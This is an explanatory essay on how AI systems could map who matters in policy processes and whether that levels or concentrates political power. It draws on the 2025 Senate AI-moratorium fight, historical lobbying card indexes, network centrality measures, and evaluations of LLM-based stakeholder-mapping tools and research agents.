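# AI-Enhanced Influence Targeting and the Concentration of Political Power

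## What is influence targeting, and how was it done before AI?

Influence targeting means choosing which people in a policy process to approach, and directing effort at them. Lobbyists do it for a living, and charities, trade unions, firms and governments do it whenever they want a law passed, changed or stopped. Part of the work is research into who can change a decision, what those people want and whom they listen to. The rest is meetings, letters, donations and public pressure. AI systems matter here chiefly because they can do much of the research cheaply, by reading public records and identifying who is connected to whom. This might help small groups catch up with large ones, or help the large ones pull further ahead.

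### One clause in a bill

In the spring of 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. It became a clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill, and lawmakers later changed it so that only states that backed off AI rules could get certain federal subsidies. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes the two sides. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Most Republican governors opposed the clause, as did a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent senators a letter asking them to strike it. Other signers ranged from the teachers' union AFT to the Alexander Neville Foundation.

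Much came to depend on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz worked on a compromise that would shorten the provision's term from ten years to five and exempt child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn then backed out, and on Monday night she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Some time after four in the morning, the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1.

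The policy process is the series of steps that takes a proposal to a binding decision and its execution, together with everyone who can alter it along the way. In this case, it went through a hearing in May, a weekend of bargaining and an overnight session. If the clause had survived, it would have gone on to the officials who decide which states get the subsidies. The policy network consists of the officials and organisations active on the issue and the ties among them, such as exchange of information or cooperation. One tie linked Blackburn to Nashville's country music industry, which had championed the ELVIS Act. Cruz evidently had that tie in mind when he offered to exempt the law, so the compromise was itself an example of influence targeting.

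OpenAI is a well-resourced interest, meaning an organisation with a lot of money, staff, expertise or regular contact with officials. Most such interests are large firms or business associations. A small charity that wanted the clause removed had little of any of these. Both would have benefited from an influence map, a record of who takes part in a decision, what they want, how they are connected and how much each can affect the outcome. Network researchers measure the importance of a position in a network, which they call centrality. Blackburn's was the most valuable entry on any such map in the last days of June.

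### Knowing, access, persuasion, outcome

Knowing who matters, getting access to them, persuading them, and changing the outcome are separate steps that are easy to confuse. A charity that had worked out in June that Blackburn was the senator to reach still had to do the other three.

Access means getting an official to listen, for example by securing a meeting or a reply. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, distinguish it from involvement. A group can choose how involved to be, since it can answer open consultations or send written evidence as often as it likes, but it gets access only if an official lets it in, say by inviting it to a hearing or onto a closed advisory committee. Halpin and Fraussen treat access as an exchange in which the group must offer something the official values: expertise, public legitimacy, the capacity to carry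 out a policy, or sway over public opinion. Common Sense Media was heavily involved in the fight over the clause, yet it complained that the senators had developed the compromise "without our input" (Senate Commerce Committee, *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*).

Some groups also have what Halpin and Fraussen call prominence, meaning that officials take them for granted as the voice of a whole constituency, as when ministers use "the farm lobby" and the National Farmers Union interchangeably. A group can't easily acquire prominence quickly, because it depends on how officials are used to thinking. Access also depends on conditions in the political system that an accurate map doesn't change. Labanino and Dobbins (2023), in *The Macro-Political Context and Interest Groups' Access to Policymakers*, surveyed energy, healthcare and higher-education organisations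 in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Groups had better access where more parties shared the seats in parliament, and worse access where governments had closed off deliberation.

Getting a hearing from an official does not determine what the official then does. Cruz gave Altman a hearing but needed no persuading, while Blackburn could still change her position. The compromise spared state child-safety laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organisations pointed out that this condition could still doom those laws. Cruz would not remove the phrase, and Blackburn withdrew from the compromise. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says only that the letter "appears" to have sparked her reversal. If it did, the organisations persuaded her with a letter anyone could have sent, without first winning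 a private meeting.

Influence, in the strict sense, is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the actor's effort. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stood by it, which would make whoever changed Blackburn's mind decisive. But Cruz had an obvious motive for blaming one colleague, and the opposition was broad. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) listed governors, state legislators, attorneys general from both parties, conservative pundits, faith-based organisations, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups among the opponents. Nobody can know what would have happened that week without the letter. The 99 votes to strip the clause don't show who was decisive either, since even Cruz voted for it. Labanino and Dobbins call influence "notoriously difficult to measure", which is a reason for caution when a campaign takes credit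 for a result.

AI mapping directly reduces only the work of finding out who matters. A program that reads voting records and committee transcripts might put Blackburn at the top of a list, but it cannot make Blackburn's office return a call, and someone still has to do the persuading and vote-counting. Chatbots that draft letters do affect persuasion, but that is a separate use with separate effects. Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, wrote within weeks of ChatGPT's launch that "knowing which legislators to target isn't itself enough". Better knowledge does save effort later, because a charity that picks the right five offices can avoid spending its year on fifty wrong ones.

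### Memory, card files and directories

Before there were databases, knowledge of whom to influence was mostly in people's heads. Sanders and Schneier describe human lobbyists as relying on decades of experience, which is scarce and therefore expensive. That experience is also hard to use in another state, because law, procedure and political structure vary so much, so lobbying firms tend to work within one state.

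Lobbyists supplemented memory with lists, which took work to maintain. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congressional Directories*, the official directory of the US Congress names each office's staff but gives no individual contact details for them. Lobbyists who wanted those had to phone the offices regularly and ask who worked there, on which issues, and where they had worked before. Bloomberg Government sells a substitute for this work, so it has reason to stress the tedium, but the difficulty is plausible, and an outdated list can send a lobbyist to the wrong person.

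In 1917, when women in much of the United States could not vote, Maud Younger took over the lobbying committee of the National Woman's Party, which was pressing Congress for a constitutional amendment on women's suffrage. Her team kept one of the most elaborate handmade influence maps on record, a card index with twenty-two different cards for each senator and representative. The National Park Service's *Lobbying for Suffrage* lists what the cards covered, including the man's family, financial supporters, clubs and lodges, newspapers, golf partners and whether he drank. The New York Times' *Her Pressure on Congress* (1919) made the index public, and reporters doubted that the women could have gathered so much without private detectives. Younger replied that the party was organised all over the country.

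After each visit, lobbyists recorded the legislator's excuses in Younger's index, which became known as the "Deadly Political Index", and the party used them to decide how to press him. If a congressman said that his constituents did not want suffrage, the party often sent someone to his district, and letters from voters there began to arrive. He might also get a call from a prominent donor or from his own mother. According to the National Park Service's *Suffrage in 60 Seconds*, 22 senators came to support suffrage from 1916 on, and the amendment passed Congress in June 1919. It is impossible to say how much the cards contributed, because no convert admitted that they were a factor and a rival organisation was lobbying the same men by other means. To preserve access to legislators, Maud Wood Park's "front door lobby" sent women out in pairs with orders to be courteous and to do nothing that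 would keep the next visitor from being received.

Younger's index drew on volunteers across the country, but later lobbyists could buy much of the same information. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbyists and Interest Groups* lists printed reference works such as *The Capital Source*, an annual guide to government, media and corporate officials in Washington. By 2014 the publisher Columbia Books had a subscription database of more than 7,000 congressional staff and 28,000 federal lobbyists. It announced in *Lobbyists.info unveils 90,000 links from government relations professionals to Congressional staff positions* (2014) that subscribers could now also search for former staff, back to 1987. The 90,000 links trace the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and lobbying jobs, so a firm that wanted to reach a particular senator could look up which lobbyists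 had once worked in that office. Publishers were thus selling influence maps well before language models existed, though only subscribers could use them.

### Power mapping

Activists teach a cheaper version of the same work, called power mapping. Campaigners have used it widely since the 1980s, according to Beautiful Trouble's *Power mapping*, an online guide for organisers. Versions differ in detail but follow the same sequence of steps.

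The mapper begins by finding the decision-maker. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Power Mapping Your Way to Success* (2018) describes starting with a concrete change, such as a specific rule or contract, then working out where that change happens and who can make it. The best target has a great deal of authority and is "vulnerable or movable in some way". Beautiful Trouble gives the hypothetical example of a village in Mali whose land a Canadian mining company is polluting. The villagers could target the regional director or the chief executive in Canada, but they may have no leverage over either. Mapping may instead lead them to the Malian government, and then to a particular official within it.

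Advocates then sort everyone else. Main Street Alliance's training material for advocates uses four groups: allies, opponents, persuadable people, and influencers, who hold informal power over the decision-maker. The Commons Library's *Power Mapping* describes a sorting workshop that takes one to two hours. Participants write names on cards and place them on a grid, with power over the decision on the vertical axis and support for the group's aim on the horizontal axis. They move the cards until the map "feels right".

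The last and most laborious part is tracing who influences the decision-maker. The Union of Concerned Scientists recommends questions that Younger would have recognized: who gives the target money, whose advice the target takes, which newspapers are friendly, and who the target's golf partners are. People who can sway the main target become "secondary targets", and Beautiful Trouble advises drawing a separate map around each of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists then ranks these people by their leverage and how easy they are to reach, so that the group doesn't pass over a local minister whom a member knows in favor of a powerful donor whom nobody in the group can contact.

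If a child-safety charity had done this exercise on the 2025 clause, it would have listed Cruz as powerful and opposed and Blackburn as powerful and movable, then drawn lines from Blackburn to musicians, parents and Republican governors. The exercise costs almost nothing, but it relies on what the people in the room already know, and a charity whose staff have never worked near the Senate may not know that Blackburn is wavering. Maps also go out of date, and Beautiful Trouble tells campaigners to revise them as power shifts. Some entries last longer. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* puts Cruz and Blackburn at the centre of AI legislation again in July 2026, when they reportedly met Trump at the White House.

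Replacing guesswork with data used to take a team. *Influence Mapping State of the Art* (Austen, Duvernois and Matsushita, 2015) surveyed projects that mapped power from public records, mostly to hold the powerful to account. Teams of three to ten people were common, combining investigative, legal, programming and design skills, and one-person projects were very rare. Much of the work was writing programs to collect data from websites and then cleaning that data. The team behind the Kenyan project Open Duka sometimes had to type in records by hand, and the software they tried for extracting names from documents failed to recognise African ones. Nearly all the projects were short of money, and long-term ones relied on grants that lasted a few years.

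### Gooen's proposal

The idea of handing this labour to AI appeared in April 2025 in *Nuanced Models for the Influence of Information* (Gooen, 2025), a short forum post about a different problem: how sources such as forecasting sites affect decisions. Gooen argues that information passes through networks of people. An article influences Sally, who tells Mark, who develops the idea and passes it to Will, and the effect weakens with distance without vanishing. In Gooen's view, people tend to assume instead that a source either determines a critical decision or has no effect, so one the president does not cite is worthless. Gooen compares a useful source to "a voice in the room" that adds something on some topics and not on others.

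In an appendix, Gooen proposes a tool that would map which journalists, authorities and intellectuals the forecasting site Metaculus influences, and whom those people influence in turn. Gooen writes that agents built on large language models, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, "could potentially make useful attempts" at such an analysis. The post contains no test of this, but a commenter had Anthropic's model Claude make three attempts at a similar app for AI policy and described the result as clearly broken. Gooen's aim was to estimate the value of information, but the resulting chart would be a power map with secondary targets traced several steps out, which is the part that exhausts people who make these maps with cards in a workshop. The tools have since improved. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a congressional staffer whose program went through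 114,647 social media posts and tracked factions among House Democrats.

### Levelling or amplifying

If anyone can get a decent influence map for a few dollars, the gap in influence between weakly and strongly resourced groups might narrow (a levelling effect) or widen (an amplifying effect). Sanders and Schneier described both possibilities in 2023. Few people can afford an experienced lobbyist, but anyone could have access to software that devises strategy. However, carrying out a strategy still takes money and insiders with access to the legislature, and Sanders and Schneier expected the biggest institutions to use the new techniques most successfully. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), they again describe both tendencies, with elites using AI to tighten their control and outsiders using it to do work that once took a well-funded campaign. They say the result depends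 on who controls the technology and how people use it.

Beyond changing single clauses, a large and lasting amplifying effect could contribute to an extreme concentration of power, in which a few actors can disempower most people in a way that is hard to contest or reverse. Which effect is larger depends on how much of a small group's disadvantage comes from not knowing whom to approach, and how much comes from other things it lacks.

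## How can anyone measure who matters in a policy process?

An influence map is useful to a small group only if it correctly identifies who has influence, and social scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to do that. A researcher can look up who holds formal powers such as votes and vetoes, ask insiders whom they consider influential, or work out each person's position in a network of contacts. These methods often produce different lists of people.

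### Votes, vetoes and agendas

Formal power consists of the votes, vetoes and agenda control that the rules give a person. Agenda control is the right to decide which proposals come up and in what order. Formal power is the easiest kind to look up because constitutions, statutes and rules of procedure set it out. Quantifying it is harder because a party with twice as many votes as another doesn't necessarily have twice the power.

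Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the best-known voting-power index in 1954. In their model, voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. The voter who brings the supporters up to the quota, the number of votes needed to win, is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

Suppose party A has three votes, B has two and C has one, and the quota is four. The parties can arrive in six orders. In the order ABC, B raises the total from three to five, so B is pivotal. In ACB, C raises it from three to four, so C is pivotal. In the other four orders (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), the total stays below four until A arrives, so A is pivotal. The index is therefore 4/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/6 for C. B's second vote gives it no more power than C, because each can win with A's help and neither can win without it. If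 the quota rises to five, A and B need each other and neither needs C, so the index becomes 1/2, 1/2 and 0. At six, every party has a veto and the index is 1/3 for each. Ranking the parties by size would therefore misjudge their power at all three quotas.

The index treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so it doesn't reflect what the voters want. That is reasonable for judging whether a constitution is fair, but it makes the index less useful to lobbyists. Each US senator has one vote, so, leaving aside the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, the index is 1/100 for every senator, including Marsha Blackburn during the fight over state AI laws.

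The index also fails to measure agenda control. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have one vote each and must choose among bills x, y and z. From best to worst, Ana ranks them x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, x, and Carla ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If everyone votes for the bill they like better at each stage, a chair who puts x against y, and then the winner against z, gets z. A chair who starts with y against z gets x, and one who starts with x against z gets y. All three members have the same voting power, yet whoever sets the order chooses the law. Chairing the Senate Commerce Committee gave Ted Cruz some power of this sort, which a count of votes would not measure.

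### Asking insiders

The reputational method is to ask well-informed people who is influential. The sociologist Floyd Hunter popularized it in the 1950s with a study of Atlanta. C. Wright Mills, in *The Power Elite* (1956), looked instead at who held the top posts in corporations, the military and government. According to Domhoff, a sociologist of American elites, the pluralists accepted neither approach. They thought power in America was spread over many shifting groups, and stressed that policy-makers' social origins and careers have no direct relationship to their decisions.

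Insiders know things that appear in no public record, for example that a committee chair signs whatever one aide drafts. But when asked who matters, they tend to name people they know. Heinz warns in *Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* that relying on reputation steers researchers towards limited circles of acquaintance, which makes a network look denser than it is and can make some people look central only because of the method.

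Asking people to name their contacts can have the same effect. In the 1970s the sociologist Gwen Moore studied connections among American leaders and found a "central circle" that linked business, unions, the news media and government. The underlying survey asked 545 people in top positions whom they dealt with. The network consisted of the 480 who had connections and 396 outsiders whom at least two of the leaders had named. Heinz points out that it is unsurprising to find connections among people chosen for having them. Even so, only 0.7% of the possible ties among these 876 people existed, or about six contacts per person.

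Edward Laumann and David Knoke's *The Organizational State* (1987), a study of American energy and health policy, reported a high correlation between how often other organisations named an organisation as among the most influential and how often it appeared in newspaper stories, congressional hearings, court briefs and interviews with officials. Software that counted mentions in such records would therefore roughly reproduce what insiders think. But insiders read newspapers too, and they may call an organisation influential because they keep seeing its name.

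Scott (2010) suggests that, in some political settings, influence is better understood as a signal or a mark of status than as an input that produces outcomes. Lobbying organisations can partly manage their own reputations, although outsiders find it harder to acquire one than established "players" do. On this view, a survey of insiders identifies the organisations that others treat as important. Being treated as important may bring an organisation meetings and clients even if it has never changed a vote.

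Some researchers have therefore studied where reputations come from. Ingold and Leifeld (2016), in *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation*, examine whether formal institutions and network structure explain them. They compare collaborative with adversarial networks, both when governments make decisions and when they carry them out. Fischer and Sciarini (2015), in *Who is influential and why?*, study what determines reputational power in Swiss politics. If insiders call an agency powerful mainly because the law gives it authority, or because everyone talks to it, asking them adds little to what statutes and records of contacts already show. Agreement among the three methods would then be weak evidence that any of them is right.

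### Position in a network

Network researchers start from a table of who has a tie to whom. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if persons i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't. Three common measures of centrality come from this table.

Degree is the number of ties a person has:

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Betweenness is a measure of brokerage. For every pair of other people, s and t, one finds the shortest paths between them and asks what fraction run through i. If pₛₜ is the number of shortest paths and pₛₜ(i) is the number that pass through i, then

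Bᵢ = Σ pₛₜ(i) / pₛₜ, summed over all pairs s and t that don't include i.

Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for ties to people who are themselves central. Each person's score eᵢ is proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores:

μeᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼeⱼ

where μ is the largest number for which these equations have a solution other than all zeros (the largest eigenvalue of the table).

In a hypothetical network of nine people, eight form two groups of four in which everyone knows everyone else. The ninth person, X, knows one member of each group, and there are no other ties. X might be a former aide who still talks to one staffer in each party. X has the fewest ties, with two, while X's two contacts have four each and the other six people have three each. But X has the highest betweenness, 16, because there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs made up of one person from each group, and every path between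 them runs through X. Each contact lies between three fellow group members and the five people on the far side (X and the other group), which gives 3 × 5 = 15. The remaining six people score zero. X has the lowest eigenvector centrality, at 0.63 when the contacts score 1 and the other group members score 0.85.

A lobbyist would rank X at the bottom by counting ties but at the top by looking for brokers. The top ranking depends on X's two contacts not talking to each other directly. If they start to, the shortest paths bypass X, and X's betweenness drops from 16 to 0. A lobbyist whose map missed this one tie would still target X as a broker, even though nobody needs X to reach anyone else.

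### The key player

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, rank people by how much total activity would fall without them. In their model each player i chooses a level of effort xᵢ. Leaving out a term for rivalry among all the players, the payoff is

uᵢ = αxᵢ − ½βxᵢ² + λ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where gᵢⱼ records the ties. The first term is the direct benefit of effort and the second is its rising cost. The last term makes effort more rewarding for people whose contacts also make an effort, as when one campaigner's work makes another's more worthwhile. A player's best choice is therefore xᵢ = (α + λ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ)/β, which rises with the effort of that player's contacts. Their effort depends on their own contacts in turn, and the feedback settles down only if λ/β is less than 1/μ.

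When it does settle, each player's effort is proportional to a quantity called Bonacich centrality, bᵢ. This is a count of all the paths that start at i, including those that double back, in which a path of k steps has weight aᵏ and a = λ/β. Taking someone out of the network removes that person's own effort and also discourages everyone whom it had encouraged. Ballester and colleagues prove that the person whose removal reduces total effort most is the one with the highest value of

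cᵢ = bᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

where mᵢᵢ is the same weighted count for paths that start and end at i.

The key player need not be the most active one. In the paper's example of eleven players, player 1 connects two tightly knit groups of five. Player 2 has more direct ties than player 1 and has the highest Bonacich centrality whether a is 0.1 or 0.2. Player 2 is also the key player when a is 0.1. When a is 0.2, indirect effects count for more, and player 1 becomes the key player with a score of 41.67 to player 2's 40.33.

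For the nine-person network above, with α = β = 1 and a = 0.2, the formula gives a total effort of 24.4 and the following ranking.

| Person | Ties | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | Loss of total effort without this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 16 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| Each of X's contacts | 4 | 15 | 1.00 | 7.1 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 5.7 |

Although X is the indispensable broker, removing X would reduce the network's total activity the least, because X has only two people to encourage and the groups mostly keep themselves going. At a = 0.3, X moves up to second place, still behind the two contacts. The measures give different rankings because each assumes a different process. Betweenness is suitable when messages or bargains must pass from person to person along the shortest route, while the key-player measure is suitable when people spur each other on. Ballester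 and colleagues note that the field has no systematic criterion for choosing the right measure for a given situation.

Working down a ranked list may not give the best group of targets. In the eleven-player example with a = 0.2, the best single player to remove is player 1, but the best pair is players 2 and 7. Picking the best target and then the best remaining one gives players 1 and 2, which is a worse pair. A charity that can approach only five offices should therefore not assume that the top five on its list make the best set.

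Lobbyists seldom want to remove anyone, but the paper also covers a planner who sets one person's effort at a chosen level. Removal is the case where that level is zero. This planner resembles a foundation deciding which campaign group to fund. The planner is less like a charity looking for a senator who might change sides, because the model covers how hard people work and includes no opponents to persuade.

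### The hollow core

The most thorough attempt to map American lobbying by hand began in the early 1980s and led to *The Hollow Core* (1993), by John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury. It covered agriculture, energy, health and labour policy. To find out which organisations took part, the team first searched newspaper stories and congressional hearings, asked officials which organisations contacted them, and used a published directory of Washington representatives. These sources yielded 7,445 organisations. The directory listed 2,638, so a map built from it alone would have left out almost two thirds of the participants.

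The researchers then interviewed 776 lobbyists and other representatives in 1983 and 1984. As Heinz describes, they gave each respondent a list of 72 notable Washington representatives, eighteen from each policy area, and asked which of them would help briefly without charging a fee. The median respondent named three, and 22% could name none. The resulting maps placed notables close together if they shared acquaintances. The four policy areas formed a rough circle with an empty middle. Even Clark Clifford and Thomas Boggs, among the most famous lawyer-lobbyists in Washington, were off to one side among particular client groups.

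The maps of single policy areas had no central brokers either, which suggests that specialisation alone doesn't explain their absence, even though few people work on both farm subsidies and hospital bills. In labour policy, the notables fell into two columns, unions and management, with nobody between them. When the researchers asked the notables about each other, management representatives claimed 15% of the possible ties with union lobbyists, and the union side claimed only 5%. In energy policy, notables in the same cluster of interests had 65% to 79% of the possible ties with one another, but no more than 29% with those in another cluster.

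The maps' one large omission was government officials, although the American Bar Foundation's *The Hollow Core*, a summary of the project, mentions interviews with 300 of them. Heinz concedes that officials may have been the brokers, and most of Moore's central circle held government office. In a later study of criminal justice in Cook County, Illinois, 152 of the 211 respondents were officials, and they weren't in the middle either. Judges clustered with judges, and prosecutors with the police and crime reporters. But a county's courts are very different from Congress, so the study only partly answers the objection.

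The choice of whom to include matters in other ways too. The researchers picked notables for their prominence, and prominent people are more likely to be advocates than go-betweens, who often prefer to work out of sight. Other networks did have people in the middle. Heinz and colleagues mapped 54 lawyers who each worked with at least three conservative organisations, and found six well-placed mediators, including former attorney general Edwin Meese. They also mapped 119 organisations involved in legal controversies of 2004 and 2005, such as abortion, guns and asbestos claims, and found a clear core of business interests, including the US Chamber of Commerce, General Electric and Citigroup. The Sierra Club was on the edge, no doubt because the chosen issues weren't environmental. Yet Heinz and colleagues' map of 46 leading lawyers for these organisations had no one in the middle. Heinz compares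 all these studies and admits that no neat explanation covers them.

Public records now allow maps on a much larger scale. In *The two worlds of lobbying*, LaPira, Thomas and Baumgartner (2014) used 248,543 disclosure reports from 1998 to 2008, covering 32,700 lobbyists. They linked two issue areas whenever the same lobbyist worked on both. Of 78 areas, about eight formed the core in a typical year, and budgets, health, taxes and trade belonged to it every year. Lobbyists in the core served more varied clients and spread their work over more issues, while specialists worked on the periphery. The centre of this map consists of subjects rather than people, so the finding is consistent with *The Hollow Core*. Congress's tax and spending bills bring thousands of lobbyists together without putting any one of them in charge. In related work, Kim and Kunisky's *Mapping political communities* (2021)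 applies statistical analysis to lobbying networks in legislative politics.

A larger dataset still has the difficulties of the smaller studies. About 95% of pairs of issue areas had at least one lobbyist in common, so the core stood out clearly only after LaPira and colleagues dropped the weaker links. Lobbyists also choose which issues to report. Someone working to reduce tariffs on food might tick "food industry", "trade" or both, and some may choose a category to avoid competitors' attention. Those who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client don't have to register.

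If Washington's lobbying networks really are hollow, a small group needs a separate map of each cluster of interests and a separate way into each, because one well-connected person won't be enough. Large trade associations are better placed to act on such maps because they already have people in several clusters. But on quiet issues, the list of people who matter may be short enough for a small group to draw up and work through.

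### The limits of perfect data

If AI systems could recover every tie, vote and conversation without error, the resulting map would settle some questions, such as who holds a veto, who sets the agenda, which officials never talk to each other and who carries messages between them. It would also correct mistakes that a single missing tie can cause.

It still wouldn't produce one correct ranking. The mapmaker would have to decide whether the fight depends on votes, information or a coalition's energy, and in the nine-person example that decision moves X from last place to first. The choice is also hard to check against results, because even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened without a given person's effort. The correlation Laumann and Knoke found is between activity and reputation, neither of which proves influence.

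Ties can also result from power. Lobbyists call a committee chair because the chair controls the agenda, so call records will correctly show that the chair is important. But a charity that built up as many contacts would not gain the chair's power, and when the chair leaves the post, most of the calls will go to the successor. A network map is therefore more reliable for finding people who already have power than for working out how to gain it.

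Timing is even harder to measure. A perfect map might have shown Blackburn negotiating with Cruz in June 2025, but not that she would abandon their compromise, because she may not have known that herself. A good map can offer a shortlist of perhaps a few dozen people out of several thousand, with each person's formal powers and known allies. Choosing among them requires judging who is likely to change their mind, and about what.

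## How do AI systems map a policy process, and how well do they do it?

An AI system maps a policy process in roughly six steps. It collects public records, works out which names refer to the same person, infers what each person wants, looks for ties among them, ranks them, and repeats the work as new records appear. Older software could do parts of this, but language models make the steps that involve reading much cheaper. Every step still produces errors, and later steps build on those errors.

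### From records to a map

Collection starts with bills, votes, hearing transcripts, lobbying disclosures and news, and should end with a much smaller set of documents about one issue. Keyword searches do this badly. In *LegiGPT*, Yun and Lee (2025) looked for transport bills among the 23,655 that members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search left 3,874 bills. The language model GPT-4 then cut these to 902 by removing bills that mentioned transport only in passing, and to 577 by removing those whose main subject was something else. Some false matches occurred because the Korean word for road, *doro*, also appears inside *jedoro*, "as a system". The keywords became cleaner once the model translated the bills into English.

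The model cut the set from 3,874 bills to 577. Yun and Lee call this an improvement of about 85%, but the figure measures only the share of bills discarded. They checked random samples by hand but don't report how many relevant bills the model discarded. It probably discarded some, because it kept only bills mainly about its topic. The 2025 ban on state AI laws was one clause in a tax and spending bill, so a similar search for AI bills would probably have missed it.

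The second step links each mention in these documents to one person or organisation, so that "Sen. Blackburn", "the senator from Tennessee" and "she" all lead to the same entry. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the French energy company ENGIE uses to follow public disputes over energy projects. The system searches for names from a list of participants, and a language model replaces pronouns and vague phrases with full names. In one example, "He gave an opinion against the park installation" becomes a sentence that names the mayor, the town and the solar park. If the model picks the wrong mayor, the mistake is hard to spot because the later steps work from the rewritten sentence. Common names also cause false matches, and anyone missing from the list stays off the map. Chenene and colleagues tested the later steps but relied on standard methods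 for this one.

In the third step, the system turns people's statements into positions. To test the ENGIE tool, researchers compared the model's labels with those of three annotators, who labelled 350 arguments about one project as for, against or neutral. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). For arguments tied to a particular participant, the model averaged 0.77, close to an estimated 0.81 for people on a similar task. But it scored 0.94 on opposing arguments and only 0.63 on supportive ones, and about a third of the arguments it labelled supportive were not. That may be good enough for a company that wants early warning of protests, but it is less useful to a charity looking for officials it might persuade, since most of those are neither loud opponents nor firm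 supporters.

Models can also guess views that people haven't stated. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and both reliably identified users' political alignment, even from discussions that weren't explicitly political. The paper warns that such inferences invite misuse. However, political alignment is a poor predictor of positions on a single clause. Cruz and Blackburn are both Republicans, so inferring their alignment would not show where they differed.

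A model may also represent some groups' views better than others'. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written comments on proposed US regulations, includes a way to measure this. It pairs a model's claims with real commenters' claims about the same provision and calculates, for each type of stakeholder, how often they agree rather than conflict.

The fourth step is to extract ties between participants. The ENGIE system links two participants when one explicitly refers to the other in a statement, so a denunciation counts as much as an endorsement. Around the Montagne de Lure in southern France, the resulting network showed tight clusters of people opposed to solar projects, and intermediaries who connected them to supportive municipalities. Chenene and colleagues take the clusters as a sign of coordinated activism, but opponents who merely quote one another would produce the same clusters.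 Public records also leave out most private contact, such as phone calls between lobbyists and committee aides.

The fifth step is ranking the participants, and the result depends on which measure of centrality the mapmaker picks. The ENGIE map uses a simpler measure, drawing participants larger the more often they mention the dispute in their own statements. A campaigner who mentions it often can therefore appear larger than the official who signs the permit but rarely mentions it. None of the tests in this section compares a ranking with who changed a decision.

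The last step is to keep the map current. ENGIE's teams started with about 600 documents per project and added about 20 a month. A machine can process that many easily, but a map built from documents can't show that someone has changed their mind until a document records it.

Errors accumulate over these steps. If each of five steps were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, only 59% of entries would get through all five without an error. A second model can check the first, but it also makes mistakes. In a test of 739 samples, ENGIE's checker caught 75% of unsupported arguments but also rejected 55% of the sound ones, and about 23% of the arguments it let through were unsupported. Project teams nonetheless judged 75% of about 200 arguments relevant or useful. A tool like this can help a team decide what to read first, but somebody still has to read the sources before acting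 on them.

### What agents add

Commercial platforms did some of this work before language models. According to the Public Affairs Council's *Government Relations Tracking & Analytics Tools for EU Public Affairs*, the field began largely with software for monitoring policy and mapping stakeholders. Quorum, one of the bigger platforms, combines bills, hearings and officials from many jurisdictions. Its rival FiscalNote has a large contact directory and lets clients build pages for the people they want to follow. Users of these tools choose the searches and interpret the results themselves.

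An agent can take over much of that. Given a question in ordinary language, it chooses a database, reads the results and decides what to look up next. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built one called CongressRA for scholars of the US Congress. It can query Congress's live data service, tables of votes and committee assignments, summaries of more than 80,000 bills, and nearly 700,000 *New York Times* articles. It searches the summaries and articles by meaning, so it can find a relevant bill that doesn't contain the words in the question.

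Loffredo and Yun used CongressRA to update a measure of legislative gridlock, the share of prominent issues on which Congress passes no law. For the original version, published in 1999, the political scientist Sarah Binder and a research team read more than 15,000 newspaper editorials. Loffredo and Yun needed only three prompts for each two-year Congress. For 2019 and 2020, the agent identified ten issues, six of which had led to at least one law, so gridlock was 0.40. The agent saved labour, but its accuracy is largely untested, because nobody scored it against a known answer and the years it covered don't overlap with Binder's. It also set poor cut-offs for relevance, and the researchers had to go through its lists of bills by hand.

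By late 2026, a single staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had built a more ambitious program, largely with Claude. The program, described by Mesa, followed factions among House Democrats. It downloaded posts from hundreds of accounts, recorded which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks, and drafted lines for him to use against Republicans. It also gave strategic advice. After a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI, it recommended hearings or oversight "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the case shows how much one staffer can now automate but not whether the advice was any good.

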